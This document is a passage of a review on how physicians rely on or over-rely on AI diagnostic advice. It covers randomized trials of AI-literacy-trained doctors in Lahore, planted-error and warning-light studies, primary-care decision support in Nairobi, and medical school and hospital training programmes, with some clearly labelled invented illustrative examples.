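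To measure over-reliance, the trial also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it, and recorded what it would have suggested. Doctors and AI systems often make the same mistake independently, so a physician who agrees with a wrong suggestion has not necessarily been influenced by it. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56.9% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 40.4% of the time if it was hidden.

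The adjusted difference was 17.0 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result is compatible with both no over-reliance and a great deal of it. The published counts allow the same comparison for correct suggestions.

| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor matched it when hidden | Doctor matched it when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

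Showing physicians the assistant's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. These raw figures aren't adjusted for differences between physicians and cases, but there is no sign in them that the brief on-screen reasons helped physicians tell good suggestions from bad. The counts also imply that, when the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis was correct in about 14 of 47 consultations with the suggestion hidden and 6 of 51 with it shown. Every visible suggestion came with reasons, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

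The benefit appeared to be concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points, while in the easiest quarter it lowered accuracy by 8. The researchers rightly treat this as exploratory, because they defined hard cases as those that the few physicians working without the assistant often got wrong. Some cases will have counted as hard only because those physicians happened to get them wrong, and the assistant would seem to help on such cases even if it had no effect.

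In real clinics, under-reliance on AI may be a larger problem than over-reliance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomised groups of clinicians or patients rather than individuals. Experts reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts from a language model and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. The trial found no evidence that the system improved antibiotic prescribing or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

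### Deference to reasons and to agreement

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should stop presenting written reasoning to users as an explanation. Their paper is a conceptual argument and had no participants. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Written reasoning resembles human deliberation, so people come to see the system as something capable of judgement.
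2. People also tend to believe that machines are more objective and better informed than they are.
3. Together, these beliefs lead people to let the system's reasons replace their own weighing of the evidence.

Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some participants, shown explanations that contradicted known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also point out that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model. They argue that even a perfectly faithful account would not be enough, because it could accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer without leading anyone to reject that answer, and because a medical judgement has to draw on more than one source of information. They would rather rely on clinical studies of whether a tool works, as London proposes, and they want AI literacy courses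 to warn against asking models for reasons.

The experiments support this argument only in part. Song's readers accepted wrong diagnoses more often when the rationale was better, as Lack and colleagues would expect. But Spitzer's radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses no more often with reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, and they might have made fewer correct diagnoses without the reasoning. Deference probably also depends on how much the reader knows. Lack and colleagues describe dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay participants. Experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. Results from the general public may therefore exaggerate the danger for specialists.

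That caution applies to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which Spitzer also worked on and in which none of the 240 participants took part as clinicians. They were adults in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and they received advice from GPT-5.1 while judging whether asking prices were reasonable. The question it studies also arises in radiology, where a model may combine a scan with a patient's history and laboratory results. If the model shows what it concluded from each source separately, people might notice when the sources conflict and take more care.

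Half the participants saw only the overall advice. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, such as mileage and age. The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the overall advice when it was right (74.7% versus 69.8%), but less likely to override it when it was wrong (35.8% versus 41.9%).

All of this change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, seeing the agreement reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. In a hospital, matching conclusions from a scan and a blood test could look like two independent opinions even if one model had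 produced both.

When the verdicts conflicted, people overrode about 46% of wrong advice whether or not they saw the conflict. The display did not explain what a conflict meant, and in this experiment a conflict did not indicate how accurate the AI was. The researchers suggest showing separate verdicts only when they disagree, and telling users if disagreement predicts errors in a particular system. They have not yet tested either idea.

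## Three trials with physicians trained in AI literacy

AI literacy training also aims to teach people when an AI tool is likely to be wrong. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and three medical institutions in Lahore, Pakistan, have run three randomised trials with physicians who had completed such training. In each trial, the physicians diagnosed clinical vignettes, and some or all of them could consult a version of ChatGPT.

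### Access to GPT-4o

Sixty licensed physicians took part in the first trial between December 2024 and May 2025, and 58 finished it. LUMS, announcing the trial's publication in *Nature Health*, describes 20 hours of structured training in using AI tools effectively and recognising their errors. The researchers then randomly assigned each physician to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

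The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Their answers earned points, which graders converted to a percentage.

According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

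GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected some of its correct answers or questioned it less effectively than the researchers did. In 31% of cases, however, physicians did better than the AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, said these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. This is a reason to keep a physician involved, but it doesn't show that the course helped, since physicians without AI training may recognise red flags just as well.

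### Planted errors

The average of 71.4% mixes cases that GPT-4o got right with cases that it got wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the second trial, in which the researchers controlled which advice was wrong. They tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

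Half the physicians received GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations for six vignettes. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the registration, calls the errors subtle but clinically significant and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

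| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six vignettes, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. The drop would be larger among physicians who looked at the recommendations, because the errors could not have misled those who didn't.

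Most of the harm was probably to the diagnosis itself. The top diagnosis could earn 18 points in this trial, compared with 2 in the first, and each next step could earn only 1. If graders gave one point for the findings in favour of each diagnosis and one for those against it, a case was worth 30 points, and the top diagnosis accounts for about three quarters of the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores. Because the scoring changed, the 73.3% in this trial can't be compared with the 71.4% in the first.

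The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but neither group worked without AI, so they can't establish how much of the loss came from that bias. Suppose physicians would diagnose a case correctly 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with correct advice. If they ignored every wrong recommendation, they would still score 60% on the flawed cases, 30 points below the group with correct advice. Only a score below 60% would show that the wrong advice itself made them less accurate. The hidden suggestions in the Madrid trial by Cusacovich and colleagues made it possible to compare physicians' scores with their unaided level.

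### A warning beside the advice

The third trial added a cue intended to help physicians identify which particular recommendations were wrong, which they cannot learn from a course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 physicians with AI training and gave them recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes. Both groups received flawed advice on three vignettes and sound advice on the other three, and could again choose whether to look at it.

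One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a rating of the particular recommendation and a coloured light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registration, gives the rules for the light:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy
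- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%
- green if it was 100%, though still with a caution

For example, if ChatGPT's general accuracy is 85% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%, the ratings average 75% and the light is red. If the third rating were 94% instead, the average would be 93% and the light would be orange.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped. This matters for any legal duty to disclose such a figure. The light seems more likely to have helped, since the general figure is the same whether a recommendation is right or wrong.

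The 7.6-point gain is again an average over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. But some of it could have come from physicians accepting sound advice more readily when the light was green or orange, which would reduce under-reliance but not help them catch mistakes.

Planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be on a ward. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, so any of the three other models that could solve the case was likely to rate the altered version poorly. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely on cases that are hard for every model, where the others could make the same mistake and rate the advice highly. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

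The 7.6-point gain also doesn't show that the warning prevented half of the 14.0-point loss found in the planted-error trial. The trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the later one had no group with error-free advice, so the size of its loss without the warning is unknown.

### No untrained group

All the physicians in the three trials had been trained in AI literacy, so none of the trials measured the effect of training. The researchers instead varied access to GPT-4o, the correctness of its advice and the warning beside it.

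The first trial had no group of physicians with access to GPT-4o but no training, so its results would look the same even if untrained physicians would also have gained 27.5 points from using it. LUMS nevertheless takes the trial to suggest, perhaps correctly, that access to AI tools is not sufficient and that training in how to evaluate their output is essential.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the planted-error trial shows only that training did not prevent the harm in these physicians. It does not show that training is useless. Without the course, they might have lost 30 points instead of 14. They might also have lost fewer than 14, if 20 hours of practice with ChatGPT had made them more comfortable relying on it.

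### Why the American trial cannot fill the gap

An earlier trial seems to supply the missing group, physicians given AI without training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose vignettes with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. The researchers gave no training in using it, and 29 of the 50 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. Scores were 2 points higher with access to GPT-4, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8.

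Cusacovich and colleagues contrast this result with other recent work, which they say suggests that language models may help more when physicians also receive AI-literacy training. The gain was 27.5 points in Lahore and 2 points in the American trial, so a direct comparison would attribute the 25.5-point difference to training. The full results suggest another explanation. The American figures are medians and the Lahore figures are means.

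| | American trial | First Lahore trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without a language model | 74% | 43% |
| Physicians with a language model | 76% | 71% |
| Language model alone | 92% | About 83% |

The trained physicians in Lahore did slightly worse with GPT-4o than the American physicians did with GPT-4. The Lahore physicians gained much more because they scored about 30 points lower than the Americans when neither group used a language model, which left them much more room to improve, with or without a course.

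The low score may reflect differences in the physicians' medical education, the resources they usually consult, the cases or the strictness of the graders. The two trials awarded points in the same way, but they took place in different countries about a year apart, used different models and had different time limits (60 and 75 minutes). Any of these differences could change how much a language model helps.

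A fairer comparison would account for how much each group could improve. GPT-4o alone scored about 39 points higher than the Lahore physicians without it, and those who used it gained 27.5 points, or 70% of that difference. The Americans gained only 2 of a possible 16 points, or about an eighth. These percentages seem to favor training, but physicians who find the cases very difficult have good reason to adopt the model's answers, and one who copied them all would gain 100% of the difference. A high percentage may therefore reflect deference, which would do harm whenever the model was wrong.

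Within the American trial, physicians who used a language model more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 (interval −7 to 16), while those who used one less often lost half a point (−8 to 7). The intervals overlap widely. Even a clear difference would not show the effect of a training course, because physicians who choose to use such tools may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to write prompts may improve performance, but their trial did not test this.

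### A trial that would measure training

The missing experiment would randomly assign physicians to an AI literacy course or a waiting list, then give both groups right and wrong advice. The planted-error trial already gave both kinds of advice to trained physicians. The waiting-list group could take a course of the same length on another subject before the test and the AI course afterward, so that everyone who takes part gets the training.

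Researchers would need to report all four results, because a course can make people generally suspicious without making them more discerning. The invented scores below compare untrained physicians with graduates of two courses.

| | Untrained | Course that improves judgement | Course that creates distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 85% | 86% | 77% |
| Wrong advice | 55% | 67% | 63% |
| Loss from wrong advice (points) | 30 | 19 | 14 |
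| Average if 10% of advice is wrong | 82% | 84% | 76% |

Wrong advice harms the distrustful graduates' performance least, but they gain so little from right advice that they do worse overall than physicians with no training. Their course would look successful in a trial that gave everyone flawed advice.

Both groups should also diagnose some cases without AI. This would show whether physicians do worse with wrong advice than with none. It would also show whether the course had simply made them better diagnosticians, which could happen if it included many practice cases.

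Such a trial would have to be larger than those in Lahore. The planted-error trial had 44 physicians and estimated the effect of wrong advice to within about 6 points either way. A rough calculation from that interval suggests that a trial of the same design would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if training halved a 14-point loss. Fewer would be enough if each physician received both right and wrong advice, because the researchers could then compare the same physician's scores under each.

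No published trial appears to have randomly assigned physicians to AI literacy training and tested them in this way. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments with a related design, in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer. They separated the effect of AI input during training from its effect during diagnosis. But the novices were learning to diagnose cancer with AI, not learning how AI fails.

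The content of the course is also unsettled. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on physicians' responses to diagnostic advice, suggests showing future users a library of selected cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but describes how to do this in practice as an open research question. A trial could compare such a library with general teaching about language models, which would help a medical school decide how to use its curriculum hours.

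### Professional experience and wrong advice

Physicians might learn caution on the job instead of from a course. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists of differing experience in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves, making the first 10 correct to establish trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

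| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to grade a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still graded most of these images wrong. Sánchez cautions that suggestions were wrong far more often than in systems now in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. As in the planted-error trial, performance with wrong advice is compared with performance with correct advice, so part of the drop may come from losing good advice.

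A smaller study compared readings with and without AI and found less effect on experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is encouraging, but each group had only three readers.

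*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that even physicians became more deferential when they saw an AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement. In the sepsis simulation, by contrast, doctors had to prescribe before they saw any advice. A course could teach physicians to commit to a diagnosis first, but a hospital could also configure its software to require this.

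Dratsch proposed other safeguards in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They include showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The first resembles the traffic light from Lahore. The mammography study did not test how the second, a form of training, affects radiologists.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

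Physicians could still learn caution from experience if they saw what happened to their patients after following the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians this feedback in two experiments. The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

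The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

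The physicians' own choices made the labels look partly true. The table applies the programmed recovery rates to the average physician's decisions.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recovered with the drug | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Recovered without the drug | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Total recovered, out of 30 | 19.4 | 14.4 |

More of the patients labelled sensitive recovered because more of them received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries without allowing for treatment would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare only treated patients, 70% of whom recovered under either label. The asthma rule arose from similarly confusing treatment with risk.

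That explanation doesn't fit the second experiment, which had 118 different physicians. In it, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug had no effect and total recoveries did not depend on the label. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

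The average physician in the second experiment left about 19 of the 30 supposedly insensitive patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered, which was enough to suggest that the drug was unnecessary. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective, particularly for the patients labelled insensitive (r = 0.57). Seeing many treated patients recover may have persuaded them that the drug worked, although just as many would have recovered without it.

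Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in such an artificial task. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and had not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental. Participants recruited through an online survey platform were also doctors only by their own account. But these objections explain the treatment decisions better than they explain the final ratings, in which the physicians judged how well the drug had worked in patients whose outcomes they had just seen.

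The researchers suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might be more inclined to test a label against the results, but the experiments did not examine this. Such doctors would have less evidence to work with in ordinary practice, where outcomes can take months to appear and patients differ in many ways at once. Sánchez similarly points out that clinicians saw the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model one patient at a time and could not judge its performance across a population. A hospital that collects results from many patients can more easily find such errors than any one of its physicians.

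## Training programmes in medical schools and clinics

Courses like the one the Lahore physicians took are new, and survey estimates of how common they are differ. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* cites a study in which 14% of American medical schools had a curriculum on generative AI. DHInsights' *At Miami's Miller School of Medicine, AI curriculum begins with art* (2025) puts the share of schools that report teaching AI at about 77%. The two surveys probably measured different things, since a school can cover AI in one lecture without having a curriculum for it.

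### Stanford's compulsory teaching

Since autumn 2025, Stanford has taught AI to all its students of medicine and physician assistant studies. According to Stanford Medicine's *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, a group of AI researchers, programmers, clinical teachers and students settled on four learning objectives:

- how different types of AI work
- how clinicians can use AI tools in practice
- the ethical and legal implications of using AI in medicine
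- how to evaluate critically the information that AI provides

Jonathan Chen, who leads the work, says that schools cannot set a lasting curriculum for AI as they can for the kidney, because the technology keeps changing. Much of the teaching therefore builds on what students already learn. They learn to judge AI results with the statistics they use for diagnostic tests, such as sensitivity and specificity. This works well for a sepsis alert, which is either on or off, but less well for a chatbot that answers open questions, because its error rate depends on what the user asks.

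Stanford Medicine also lists a session from September 2025 in which first-year students try SecureGPT, the university's private chatbot, along with OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, and Google's NotebookLM. *Stanford AI in Medical Education*, by Zahedivash, Ravi and colleagues, describes an open library of slides, web modules, classroom activities and recorded lectures that other schools can adapt. Its subjects include prompt writing, clinical reasoning with AI, data security and law. Under the university's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, students are responsible for any AI-generated content they submit, even if it is flawed, and are expected to verify it.

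Some of the programme uses AI to teach medicine. Clinical Mind AI plays a patient whom students interview aloud, then tells them which questions they should have asked. AI Clinical Coach listens while a student presents a real case to a teacher and reports whether the student reached the right diagnosis and used the relevant information. Both could make students better diagnosticians, and so more likely to notice bad advice, but neither tool's stated purpose is to show students how AI fails.

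Stanford's account describes what the course covers and the reasons for it, but gives no results from testing students on correct and incorrect AI advice.

### Competencies for clinicians in practice

Most clinicians finished their degrees before any of this teaching existed. For them, Russell, Novak and colleagues published *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023), a framework based on interviews with 15 experts. It has six domains:

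1. basic knowledge of AI
2. its social and ethical implications
3. encounters with patients in which the clinician uses AI
4. evaluation of AI tools against the evidence
5. analysis of how a tool changes the flow of work
6. continued learning and improvement in the use of AI tools

The fourth and fifth domains go beyond what most people mean by AI literacy. A nurse competent in the fifth domain would ask who receives an overnight alert and what that person is supposed to stop doing to answer it. The framework records what experts think clinicians should be able to do, but nobody has shown that clinicians competent in all six domains make fewer mistakes with AI.

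Training also reaches some clinicians more than others. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 articles published between 2016 and 2025 and found that medical AI education was fragmented, skewed towards specialties and poorly connected between career stages, particularly for generalist physicians. They propose a framework called AI-PACE that runs from medical school into practice. The gap for generalists matters because a family doctor may receive AI advice on skin, hearts and X-rays in the same week, without a specialist's experience in any of them.

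### Preparing staff for one tool

General AI literacy covers how AI models tend to fail, but training on a particular tool has to cover which patients it is meant for, its error rates, its known failures and what clinicians should do when they disagree with it. For the first Epic sepsis model, the studies at Michigan would have supplied most of this material.

| Question | Answer for staff at Michigan |
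|---|---|
| Which patients is it for? | Adults in hospital who might develop sepsis |
| How often is it wrong? | At a threshold of 6, it misses two thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight patients with an alert do not have sepsis |
| How does it fail? | It seems to follow clinicians' own suspicions, so it is least useful before anyone has ordered a test |
| What if I disagree? | Act on a clinical suspicion of sepsis whatever the score, and examine a patient with an alert before treating them |

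The last answer is a suggestion rather than a finding, but the other three show that a page of local results can be more useful than an hour of teaching on neural networks. The page would also go out of date. A hospital that moved to the second version of Epic's model would need new figures and perhaps a new rule for handling disagreement with it.

In TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, leaders at three American health systems describe how they prepare staff. NYU Langone runs a new tool in the background for months before anyone acts on its output. It then shows the alerts to a small group of physicians, who check whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. This gives trainers evidence from their own hospital. They train only the clinicians who will use the tool, so they can go into more detail.

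Vanderbilt combines learning modules with practice in a simulated record system that contains no sensitive patient data. When a tool goes live, colleagues who already know it are available to answer questions. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt points out that in a simulation people have an hour set aside and no pager going off, so good performance there may not carry over to a ward.

Mayo Clinic asks the clinicians who pilot a tool what training their colleagues will need, which may range from a short worksheet to hands-on practice. Ninety days after introducing the tool, the clinic checks how many clinicians use it repeatedly and asks them about their experience. It also reads requests to the IT desk and develops more training if the same difficulty keeps appearing.

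These are leaders' descriptions of their own programmes, not trials. The measures they mention mostly concern adoption, and by that standard a clinician who used a faulty tool every day would count as a success. Paul Testa of NYU Langone says that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much weight each factor had in the recommendation. That is an improvement only if the additional alerts they accepted were correct, and the article doesn't report whether they were.

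### Practising with advice that is sometimes wrong

A course can instead let learners practise disagreeing with AI. The following exercise is invented, and takes about ten minutes per case.

1. The student reads about a 61-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 168/90 in the right arm and 132/80 in the left. His heart tracing shows only minor changes. The student puts aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) first and a heart attack second, and writes down the finding that decided it.
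2. The AI's advice appears. It gives a heart attack as the diagnosis, cites the man's age, his pain and the tracing, and recommends a drug to prevent clotting. With a torn aorta, that drug could be fatal.
3. The student keeps or changes the ranking and has to name any finding that the AI's diagnosis leaves unexplained. Here it is the difference between the two arms.
4. The teacher reveals the scan, which shows a dissection, and puts the student's two rankings side by side.

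The third step matters most because it gives the student something to check besides how convincing the advice sounds. The feedback is also more informative when the student commits to an answer first, because the teacher can see how the AI's advice changed that answer. The next table gives one student's results over 20 such cases.

| | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (14 cases) | 8 | 13 |
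| AI wrong (6 cases) | 4 | 2 |
| All 20 cases | 12 | 15 |

The middle row shows that wrong advice led the student to abandon two of the four diagnoses they had right, and they should review those two cases with the teacher. A student who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that following the AI was a good policy. The teacher should also explain that the AI was wrong 30% of the time here, because a student who expected the same error rate from a more reliable tool would reject too much good advice.

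Real students show the same pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heat map. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Across all participants, the gain was about the same (13.4 points), but the loss was half as large (4.8 points).

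Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a training exercise with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students first heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then worked through a case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

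Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The improvement was statistically significant overall and largest among students who had done badly at first. Part of that pattern would appear without any AI, because people with an unusually low first score tend to do better on a second attempt. No group reconsidered the case without the chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much a second look contributed.

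Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, which they call consistent with automation bias. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student whom the chatbot had persuaded to change a ranking would truthfully call it influential whether the change was good or bad. To measure whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the advice was right.

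The 26 students who did worse are better evidence of a problem. They were more than a quarter of the 91 whose accuracy changed, and they moved further from the correct answer shortly after a lecture on AI's limitations. Because every student heard the lecture, it is unclear whether it prevented any errors. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion, which corresponds to the last step of the exercise above.

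Beginners may have particular difficulty with fluent explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not started clinical training. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Students told to check the AI whenever they feel unsure would therefore miss many of the errors.

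### Coaching in Nairobi clinics

The largest test of training in routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit, while the clinician makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open, and a red alert interrupts until the clinician acknowledges it.

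Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The study covers nearly 40,000 patient visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the second group, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

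During the first month, clinicians had some initial training but no coaching. They often left red alerts unresolved, almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and thought most were good. So from March, they had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool's strengths and limitations, and they coached clinicians individually. The managers also told each clinician how often he or she left alerts unresolved and how this compared with peers.

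The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The table shows how much lower error rates were with the tool than without it in each period.

| Type of error | First month | Coaching period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
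| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions as evidence for coaching. But during the first month, Penda's engineers adjusted the tool's alerts and made it much faster, with an average response time of under three seconds. Clinicians had also had longer to get used to it. No group had the improved tool without the coaching, so the study can't separate these causes. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the changes for diagnosis and treatment could also be due to chance.

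The coaching was meant to correct under-reliance on the tool. Clinicians got credit for resolving red alerts but not for overruling wrong ones, so the coaching taught the right lesson only when the alert was right. Some clinicians described wrong alerts, including one whom the tool marked red for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts had gone back to old habits by the end of the study.

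The results could also teach clinicians how far to trust a green result. Physicians judged the diagnosis wrong in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green result for diagnosis, and the treatment wrong in 33.6% of those that ended with a green result for treatment. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed, but taking green to mean "correct" would be a serious mistake.

Better notes may account for some of the improvement. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and the raters saw only the notes, so a question asked but not recorded would look like an error. Patients reported similar outcomes. After about a week, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

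*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in the same network, which began four days after that study ended and had a separate funder. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. It measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others.

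After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with no effect. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. However, experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

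The trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice, and the researchers suggest that uneven use may have weakened the effect. That explanation would fit the idea that coaching matters but doesn't test it, because the two studies measured different outcomes and both randomised access to the tool. A direct test would give every clinician the tool and coach a randomly chosen half.

### Practising without AI

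Training clinicians to use AI well may not be enough if using it weakens the skills they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports a possible example from four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

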